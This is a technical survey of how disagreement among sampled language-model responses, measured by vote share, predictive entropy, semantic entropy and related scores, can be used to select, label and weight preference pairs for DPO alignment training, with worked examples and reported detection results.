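# Using disagreement among sampled responses to select and weight preference pairs for language model alignment

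## Preference pairs and the two uses of uncertainty

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another model) has marked as better. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Developers train large language models on these pairs after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make the models' answers more helpful, more accurate or safer.

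Preference labels cost money and are sometimes wrong, but sampling a language model several times on the same prompt costs little. The model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so its responses can differ, and how much they agree gives an estimate of its uncertainty. Since 2024, researchers have used that estimate to decide which responses to pair, which pairs to label, and how much weight to give each pair in training.

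The standard recipe for making and using preference pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they sample two responses from a model and ask people which is better. They then train the model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called DPO. The model being trained is the policy, and a frozen copy of it, the reference model, is used to measure how far the policy has moved. Responses sampled from the current version of the policy are on-policy. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that most DPO training now uses labels from a strong model rather than from people, and he considers DPO a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

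### From a pair to an update

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

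Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The assumption fails when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores fits those preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model does not remove the resulting error.

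Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to estimate $r$, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the best policy for this second step has a closed form. Inverting it expresses the reward through the policy itself:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

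Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how tightly training holds the policy to the reference model. (A further term depends on the prompt alone and cancels in any comparison.) With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is the negative log-probability of its label:

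$$\ell = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

The margin $u$ measures how far the policy has already moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over all pairs. Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to $\theta$, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model does not change, so the gradient of the loss fits on one line:

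$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales the step. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so $u = 0$ and the factor is one half for every pair. Later the factor shrinks for pairs that the policy ranks in the same order as the label and grows for pairs that it ranks in the opposite order. A pair weight separately multiplies $\ell$, and therefore the whole gradient. Dropping a pair is the same as giving it weight zero.

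A wrong label swaps $y_c$ and $y_r$, which reverses the sign of the bracket. At the start of training, one wrong label cancels one right label on a similar pair, so if 20% of labels are wrong, the average push is 60% of what clean labels would give. Wrong labels then gain influence as the policy learns. For example, if the correctly labelled pairs have taught the policy a margin of 3 in the right direction, a correct label has a factor of 0.05 and a wrong one has a factor of 0.95. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels rises. They also proved that even someone who knows a pair's true margin $d$, and thinks a flip as likely as not, has at least a $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ chance of misjudging whether a single label is flipped, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of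 3. Close pairs therefore need evidence beyond the label, and agreement among samples is one candidate.

Near-identical responses cause a different problem. Their two gradients almost cancel, so the bracket is close to zero and the model learns little from the label, whether or not it is correct. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) covers pairs of tool calls that often differ in the value of one parameter, and its plots of training loss and gradient norm confirm that the update vanishes. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programming task that asks for the largest number in a list. A rejected answer that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in exactly what the model needs to learn, whereas one that returns the largest number, but never less than zero, has the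 correct idea and differs only in a detail.

The rest of the update can also have unintended effects, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and both can lose probability while the gap widens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger experiment, they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

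Two answers can be equally good but worded very differently, in which case the bracket is large and the label is close to random. Ordinary DPO still takes a full-sized step on such a pair. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, call it a tie and argue that it should not push the policy strongly in either direction.

### Three uncertainties

"Uncertainty" has three meanings in this literature. One is the policy's uncertainty about its answer, which shows in the spread of its samples. Researchers measure that spread by counting matching final answers, grouping responses that mean the same thing (semantic entropy), or averaging the negative log-probability of the responses (predictive entropy).

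A judge can also be unsure which of two responses is better. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on more than 90% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 on only about 60%, where random choice would give 50%. Human judges also disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats much of this disagreement as a legitimate difference in values rather than error, and proposes automatic judges that predict the whole distribution of human verdicts instead of one correct label.

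A reward model can also be uncertain about its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) measures this uncertainty from the predicted probability of the label, treating values near 0 or 1 as confident. A prediction near one half may correctly reflect that either response is equally likely to be preferred, or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) targets the second case, called epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could reduce. Estimating it requires a Bayesian treatment of the reward model, which in effect compares many reward models that fit the same data.

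Sampled responses alone reveal only the policy's uncertainty, because they are drawn from the policy's own distribution. Measuring a judge's uncertainty requires having the judge compare the responses, preferably more than once, and measuring a reward model's requires having it score them. These three uncertainties can easily differ. For example, a model that writes eight limericks will write eight different ones, but a judge may spot the best immediately. The same model may give the same date for an obscure battle all eight times, even though the judge cannot tell whether it is right.

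DPO makes the two kinds of uncertainty slightly harder to separate, because the policy also serves as its own reward model through $\hat r_\theta$. The gap in $\hat r_\theta$ between two responses still falls under the reward model's uncertainty, because it requires probabilities from both the policy and the reference model and concerns which response is better, not how widely the policy's answers vary.

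### Trusting agreement or labelling disagreement

Two lines of work use the spread of samples in opposite ways. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trust answers on which samples agree. They sample eight responses to a mathematics problem, then take one with the most common final answer as chosen and one with the least common as rejected. In the first round, they drop the problem if the most common answer has less than half the votes. They weight each pair by its vote margin, which is the chosen answer's vote share minus the rejected answer's. In active preference learning, Muldrew and colleagues use disagreement to choose which prompts to have judged. They rank prompts by predictive entropy and send response pairs from the most uncertain ones to a judge.

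Suppose a model samples eight responses to each of two prompts. The easy prompt is to find 15% of 80, and seven responses give 12 while one gives 120. The hard prompt is a competition problem in counting. Its responses give five different answers, and the most common one appears three times.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per answer | 7, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Highest vote share | 0.875 | 0.375 |
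| Entropy of the answers (nats) | 0.38 | 1.49 |
| Keep if at least half agree | kept, pair weight 0.75 | dropped |
| Label the most uncertain prompt | passed over | sent to the judge |

(For simplicity, the entropy here is over final answers. Muldrew and colleagues compute it from the log-probabilities of whole responses.) With a budget of one label, the two rules select different training data.

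The rules conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they get their labels from different sources. The unsupervised version of Prasad and colleagues' method has no judge, so the vote determines the label. An answer with three votes out of eight may well be wrong, and a wrong label reverses the gradient. Muldrew and colleagues take the label from GPT-4, whose verdict does not depend on how the policy's samples divided. A developer can use both kinds of label together. Prasad and colleagues do something close to this in a second version of their method, which gives pairs a weight of 1 when the problem has a known answer and weights the rest by vote margin.

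Each rule relies on an assumption that can fail. Trusting agreement assumes that a model's mistakes vary, so that a wrong answer rarely collects many votes. But a model with a fixed misconception repeats the same wrong answer, which then enters training with a high weight. Labelling the prompts where samples disagree assumes that the policy has most to learn from those prompts. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true rate of winning comparisons exceeds the rate the policy implies, and that the size of the change is proportional to the difference. Spread among samples is at best a stand-in for that difference, since responses can vary widely, as the limericks do, when there is perhaps nothing to correct.

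Hard prompts may also be hard for the judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a language-model judge giving two-way verdicts had an agreement score of 0.80 with the annotators' winning label when three or four of the five annotators agreed, and 0.755 when only two did. The drop is small, but it occurs in the cases that the second rule might select.

### What "random" means

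The value of either rule depends on the baseline it is compared with. Random pairing draws two responses to a prompt uniformly from the same pool that the selection rule uses, then labels them in the same way. With eight responses, each of the 28 possible pairs is equally likely. A fair test also uses the same judge and the same label budget, which is the number of pairs the judge can compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline with pools of on-policy responses.

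When the eight responses are independent draws from one policy, two picked at random are statistically equivalent to two fresh samples. Random pairing is therefore equivalent to the original DPO recipe, which needs only two responses per pair. The other six are needed only for selection. Selection also changes the distribution of the comparisons, which can affect more than training speed. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy for certain objectives is the same however the responses were sampled. Without that assumption, the sampling distribution can change the policy that training produces.

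Baselines called "random" vary in how hard they are to beat. In best-versus-random pairing, discussed in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the chosen response is the best in the pool and only the rejected one is random. This is already a strong form of selection. With a faultless judge, the better of two random responses outranks on average two thirds of what the policy produces, while the best of eight outranks eight ninths. The difference is important because Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most to DPO. Picking the best of eight also requires scoring all eight responses, while picking the better of two requires only one comparison.

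Comparing against a random subset of prompts tests whether it matters which prompts go to the judge. Muldrew and colleagues use this kind of baseline, training ordinary DPO on randomly acquired data. A gain over it may come from better prompts, better pairs or both, and only a further comparison with the prompts held fixed can separate them. Training on all pairs involves no random choice, but it uses 28 labels per prompt where random pairing uses one. A selection rule that matches its performance has saved labels, though random pairing might have saved just as many.

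## Sampling responses and measuring how far they disagree

Selecting pairs by agreement requires sampling several responses to the same prompt and measuring how far they differ. Suppose a developer asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened and samples ten one-sentence responses. Six give 1869, which is correct, three give 1867, and one gives 1859. Different measures give quite different values for the disagreement among these ten responses, and the values also depend on how the developer drew the sample.

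### Drawing the samples

A small sample often makes a model look more certain than it is. If 80% of a model's responses to a prompt share a meaning, the probability that five independent draws all have that meaning is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The probability falls to 11% with ten draws and 1% with twenty. Five matching responses are therefore weak evidence of certainty. Even a model that gives an answer only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing it five times in a row. For ten matching responses to be that likely, the model would have to give the answer 74% of the time, and for twenty, 86%.

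Vote shares from ten responses are also imprecise. A share of 0.6 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 10}$, or 0.15, so a second batch of ten could easily split 7, 2, 1 or 5, 3, 2. Small samples produce many ties between prompts. Five responses can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so a score that depends only on those sizes can take at most seven values. With ten responses, the limit is 42.

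Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for a useful estimate, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten. The compute for sampling is easier to justify for preference pairs than elsewhere, because the responses used to measure disagreement are also the candidates for pairing.

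Sampling divides the model's raw score for each possible next token (a word or word piece) by the temperature $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities. At $T = 1$ the samples follow the model's own distribution, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. If a one-token answer has three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting $T = 0.5$ squares and rescales these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats without changing the model. High temperatures instead inflate measured disagreement by adding garbled responses.

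Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens, and did not find their results particularly sensitive to such details. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got their best results at temperature 0.8 in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. Using the same temperature for every prompt in a ranking probably matters more than the exact value. Even at the same temperature, scores from different models are hard to compare, partly because preference training can make a model's responses less varied.

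The developer should also sample each response from the same prompt, without the earlier responses in the context. Asking for five different answers in a single prompt takes less compute and can supply varied candidates for pairs, but the request itself creates the disagreement that the developer wants to measure. A model that always gives 1869 has to add four wrong years to comply, and its five answers then disagree as much as those of a model that is guessing. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled five solutions per problem with prompts meant to encourage diversity, so some of the spread it measured may come from the prompts.

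Rewording the question is a milder intervention. Tong and colleagues generated three paraphrases of each question and sampled eight responses to each. This required three times the sampling, but the paraphrases alone improved error detection only slightly on trivia questions and worsened it on questions about Wikipedia passages that the model could not see.

### Vote share and predictive entropy

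The simplest measure applies when a program can extract a final answer from each response and match it exactly, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. If $n_a$ of the $n$ responses give answer $a$, its vote share is

$$v(a) = \frac{n_a}{n}$$

The top vote share in the Suez example is 0.6. It would be the same whether the other four responses all gave 1867 or each gave a different year, although only the first case has a serious rival answer. Computing vote share also requires matching equivalent answers reliably, and a program that compares strings will count "1869" and "November 1869" as different answers.

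Predictive entropy needs no matching, but it does need the probability that the model gave to each token. It estimates the entropy of the model's whole distribution over responses by averaging over the samples:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x), \qquad \log p(y_i \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \log p(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x)$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$. Suppose the ten Suez sentences average 12 tokens and a log-probability of −9. Their predictive entropy is then 9 nats, and very little of it concerns the year. If $C$ is the meaning of a response $Y$, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

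$$H(Y \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(Y \mid C, x)$$

The first part is uncertainty about what to say, and the second is uncertainty about how to say it. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over strings but 0.33 over meanings. Muldrew and colleagues rank prompts by predictive entropy, which mixes the two parts, so a prompt that allows many phrasings can rank above one where the model is uncertain between two facts.

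Length distorts the measure further, because every token adds to the negative log-probability. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides each response's log-probability by $L_i$, which gives 0.75 nats per token in the example. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes uncertainty does not depend on length. The assumption can fail on trivia questions, where the expected answer is short and a long response may indicate uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Without it, a few very unlikely responses can dominate the average. Differences in wording affect the measure whether or not it is normalised.

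### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures only the first part, the uncertainty over meanings. The method samples responses, groups those that mean the same thing into clusters, and computes the entropy over the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised the formula and tested it more widely in 2024.

The grouping uses two-way entailment. A language model trained to recognise implication is given the question with each of two responses and predicts whether the first implies the second, then whether the second implies the first. The two responses share a cluster only if the model predicts implication in both directions. Both directions are needed because "it opened in November 1869" implies "it opened in 1869", but not the other way round. Each new response is compared with only one member of each existing cluster, though ten responses can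 still require up to 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that the entailment model's predictions were 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on the conversational questions in CoQA.

The probability-weighted form of semantic entropy gives each cluster $C_k$ the total probability of its sampled members, rescaled so that the clusters sum to one:

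$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \log P_k, \qquad P_k = \frac{\sum_{y_i \in C_k} p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y_j \mid x)}$$

The counting form, also called discrete semantic entropy, sets $P_k = n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is the number of responses in the cluster. It works with any model that returns text. For the Suez responses it gives

$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

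The maximum entropy for ten responses is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, reached when all ten have different meanings. If each of the six correct responses is twice as probable as each of the others, the weighted form puts 0.75 on the largest cluster and gives an entropy of 0.70 nats. Unless the developer removes duplicates first, the weighting counts likelihood twice, because likely wordings already appear more often in the sample. In practice the two forms perform about equally well.

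Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable. The 2023 formula averages $-\log P_k$ over clusters without weighting them by size, which gives 1.34 nats for the same shares. Implementations also use different entailment models, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, notes this difference in its own version. A threshold from one paper may therefore be wrong for another paper's code.

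Clustering errors can change the score more than the choice of formula does. If the entailment model splits the six correct responses into groups of four and two, the Suez score rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If it merges the 1869 and 1867 responses, the score falls to 0.33. Sometimes it is unclear whether two responses belong in the same cluster. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some responses gave the full date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The clustering separated them, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged a correct answer. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters responses by their embeddings rather than by entailment. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

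Using few samples also biases the counting form downwards, because rare meanings often don't appear. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading term of the shortfall as $(r-1)/(2n)$ nats for $r$ possible categories and $n$ samples. With three possible meanings, this term is 0.1 nats for ten samples and 0.2 for five. Because the shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings, it compresses the differences among the most uncertain prompts, which a developer may want to send to a judge.

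McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the problem by comparing ten-sample estimates with estimates from 100 samples. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across five models. Their correction for unseen meanings reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next response has a new meaning is $f_1/n$, which is 0.1 in the Suez example. A standard corrected entropy shrinks the observed shares accordingly and gives more weight to meanings that a sample could easily have missed:

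$$\hat H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k}{1-(1-\tilde p_k)^n}, \qquad \tilde p_k = \Big(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\Big)\frac{n_k}{n}$$

The Suez score rises from 0.90 to 1.06. This formula fails when every response has a different meaning, so in that case McCabe and colleagues replace the Good–Turing estimate with one based on pairwise similarities. The choice of correction seems to matter little. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared several on five models and six datasets. Five of the corrections detected wrong answers about equally well, and all five did better than both ordinary forms of semantic entropy.

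### Similarity and energy

A developer can skip the clustering and average the similarity of every pair of responses. With $e_i$ for the embedding of response $y_i$, the mean pairwise similarity is

$$\bar s(x) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Of the 45 pairs in the Suez sample, 18 agree on the year and 27 do not. If agreeing pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and disagreeing pairs 0.80, the mean similarity is 0.86. The measure requires only text and an embedding model, but embeddings mostly reflect subject and wording. "The canal opened in 1869" and "The canal opened in 1867" contradict each other but differ in only one token, so they may have a higher similarity than two correct sentences in different styles.

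Other measures keep degrees of similarity but combine them in a way that behaves like an entropy. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer sentences. Hard clusters do not record how tightly the members of a cluster agree, or how far apart two clusters are. Its alternative, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, needs only a similarity function $s$ and a scale $\tau$:

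$$\text{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(s(y_i,y_j)/\tau\big)$$

A response with many close neighbours has a large inner sum, which lowers the score. With $\tau = 1$, and a similarity of 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the Suez sample scores −2.87, on a scale from −3.30 for ten matching responses to −2.46 for ten different ones. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the inner sum for a response in cluster $k$ approaches $n_k e^{1/\tau}$. The score then equals the counting form of semantic entropy minus a constant, so both rank prompts in the same order. The two differ when similarities fall between 0 and 1.

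*Kernel Language Entropy* also generalises semantic entropy. It arranges the similarities in a matrix, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to one, and computes $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$. When similarities are all 0 or 1, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares and the Suez score is again 0.90. If the three dissenting responses had given "17 November 1869" instead of 1867, and the similarity function gave them a similarity of 0.5 to the plain "1869", the score would be 0.79. Hard clustering would give either 0.90 or 0.33, depending on one entailment judgement. The smoother score requires choosing a similarity function and is harder to interpret.

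All these measures reach their minimum when the responses are identical. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to separate one unanimous sample from another by using logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion discards their overall level, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ma and colleagues treat that level as a sign of how well training covered the subject. They average the logits $z$ of the tokens in each response, reverse the sign, and add up the results within a cluster:

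$$U(C_k) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y_i \in C_k} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} z(y_{i,t})$$

Lower energy means more confidence. If the Suez responses for 1869, 1867 and 1859 have average logits of 20, 18 and 17, their clusters have energies of −12, −5.4 and −1.7. Ten matching responses would have an energy of −20 if their average logit were 20 and −15 if it were 15, although their semantic entropy would be zero in both cases. The method requires access to logits, which many commercial services do not provide. It also depends on the overall level of the logits being meaningful, but a model's output probabilities do not determine that level.

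### Scores for prompts and scores for responses

Semantic entropy is a prompt-level score, so the Suez question gets one number, which all its responses share. This score can help a developer decide which prompts to keep or have labelled, but choosing between two responses to the same prompt requires a response-level score.

Cluster size provides one. Each response receives the share $n_k/n$ of its own cluster, so a response giving 1869 scores 0.6 and one giving 1867 scores 0.3. The vote margin is the difference between two such scores. Another option is a response's average similarity to the other samples:

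$$a_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j)$$

This works with free-form text and can separate responses within a cluster. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya et al.) takes this general approach, aggregating similarities among samples into a confidence score for a single output. Such scores can also be used in conformal prediction, which calibrates scores against labelled examples.

Many of the prompt-level measures are averages of response-level ones. Counting-form semantic entropy, for instance, is the average over responses of $-\log(n_k/n)$, and mean pairwise similarity is the average of $a_i$. The Suez sample gives these values:

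| Measure | Each 1869 response | Each 1867 response | The 1859 response | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 (highest) |
| −log of cluster share (nats) | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.90 (average) |
| Average similarity to the others | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 (average) |
| Nearest neighbour term | −3.01 | −2.72 | −2.46 | −2.87 (average) |
| Energy of the response's cluster | −12 | −5.4 | −1.7 | none |

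All five rows rank the responses in the same order here, but the order can differ in other cases. Average similarity favours typical phrasing, so it may give a correct response a lower score for its unusual style. Cluster share avoids this problem but gives all six correct responses the same score, so the developer needs another rule to choose among them. Response-level scores are also hard to compare across prompts. A share of 0.3 belongs to the second most common answer to the Suez question, but it could belong to the most common answer to a harder one.

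### How well the measures detect errors

Researchers usually test these measures on questions with known answers. They grade one response to each question, typically sampled at a low temperature, and check whether the uncertainty score is higher when the response is wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. It ranges from 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect score.

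Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised predictive entropy, so removing differences in wording helped a good deal. The average was 0.698 when they showed the model its other samples and some graded examples and asked whether its own answer was true.

More recent results vary widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) covers small models on trivia and medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) describes a detector that combines 31 features, including semantic entropy.

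| Source | Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.838, embedding variance |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama3-8B, SQuAD without passages | 0.766 | 0.728, embedding variance |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama3-8B, SQuAD with passages | 0.614 | 0.755, embedding variance |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748, semantic energy |
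| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.664, log-probability of the response |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | Llama 3.2 3B, MedicalQA | 0.688 | 0.690, log-probability of the response |
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | Falcon-7B, BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.828, counting form |
| *BEACON* | its own benchmark | 0.595 | 0.825, best combination of features |

On TriviaQA alone, semantic entropy's AUROC ranges from 0.696 to 0.884, so a good result with one model is weak evidence of a good result with another. The quality of the clustering explains some of the variation. Tong and colleagues replaced plain entailment clustering with a mixture of exact matching, embeddings and entailment. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the AUROC with passages supplied from 0.614 to 0.730 for Llama3-8B and from 0.533 to 0.706 for Qwen3-14B. The weighted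 and counting forms differ by at most 0.013 on any of the five datasets in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, so a developer with limited time should probably work on the clustering rather than on choosing between the two forms.

Simple measures can also do well. McCabe and colleagues found that an estimate of how many different meanings a model could produce matched or beat most of the entropies they tested. Asking the model directly has become more competitive too. It beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA for both of Tong and colleagues' models, with 0.864 against 0.828 for Llama3-8B. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) obtained 0.688 for self-evaluation and 0.638 for agreement among five samples, using models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of Cherif's six detectors tended to rate correct responses as more suspect than wrong ones, so it is worth checking a score's direction on a few graded examples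 before using it to select data.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested larger models on mathematics, where the entropy of final answers had an AUROC of 0.989 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic arithmetic. The study's figures are not comparable with those in the table, because it counts a problem as reliable only if all five samples are correct. Whenever two final answers differ, at least one is wrong, so any disagreement guarantees that the problem counts as unreliable. The measures can still be compared with each other. For DeepSeek R1 on the same arithmetic problems, answer entropy scored 0.899 and embedding dispersion 0.502, no better than chance. Embeddings did well on some of the factual questions in the table, but they can miss errors in mathematics because a wrong derivation can look much like a right one.

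Unanimous errors limit every measure of spread. According to *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of wrong responses whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in all those cases. On questions with a single cluster, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, Ma and colleagues found that semantic energy scored between 0.589 and 0.667. That is better than chance, but too weak to certify a unanimous answer. Token probabilities also give a partial signal. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, token-level uncertainty in single-cluster cases was typically higher for wrong responses than for correct ones on six of seven datasets.

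Chaudhury and colleagues propose a different check for unanimous samples, in which the model ranks its own solutions. In each trial the model makes four comparisons that link all five solutions, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into a ranking. A ranking that changes from trial to trial suggests unreliable reasoning even if all five final answers agree. Adding this instability to answer entropy raised the AUROC on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 0.816 to 0.843 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.759 to 0.784 for DeepSeek R1. On HotpotQA, which tests factual retrieval, answer entropy alone did better for Claude. Because the policy acts as judge, the method also includes the second kind of uncertainty, a judge's.

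These tests do not show whether a measure can pick the better response in a preference pair, because they compare responses to different questions, while a pair contains two responses to the same one. Semantic entropy gives both responses to a prompt the same score, so it can have an AUROC of 0.88 across questions and still be no better than chance at picking the better response. The tests also require right answers, which many preference prompts, such as a request for a limerick, do not have.

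### Long responses

Clustering suits responses that make a single claim. Ten biographies of the same person will rarely imply one another in full, so a strict entailment test puts each in its own cluster. The prompt then gets the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, even if the biographies agree on every date and differ only in which jobs they mention.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked long texts claim by claim. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They clustered the new answers with the original claim, computed the semantic entropy, and averaged it over the questions. These scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The procedure requires many model calls, since a biography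 with seven claims needs at least 21 extra answers, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers.

It is cheaper to compare claims across responses that already exist. Cherif's agreement score breaks each response into a set of claims $S_i$ and measures the overlap between two responses as

$$\text{agree}(y_i, y_j) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

If two responses make eight claims each and share six, they make ten distinct claims between them, and their agreement is 6/10. Averaging a response's agreement with each of the other samples gives its score. But omitting a claim lowers the score as much as contradicting it does, so a short, accurate response may score lower than a long one that repeats what most samples include. Scoring a response only by the fraction of its own claims that recur in other samples would remove the penalty for brevity, but it would reward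 responses that say very little.

### Cheaper substitutes

Sampling ten responses to every prompt in a large collection can be too expensive, particularly if most prompts will be discarded. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They sample ten responses to each training question, label its semantic entropy as high or low, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. This requires no correct answers. For a new prompt, the probe needs at most one response, and it needs none if it reads the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

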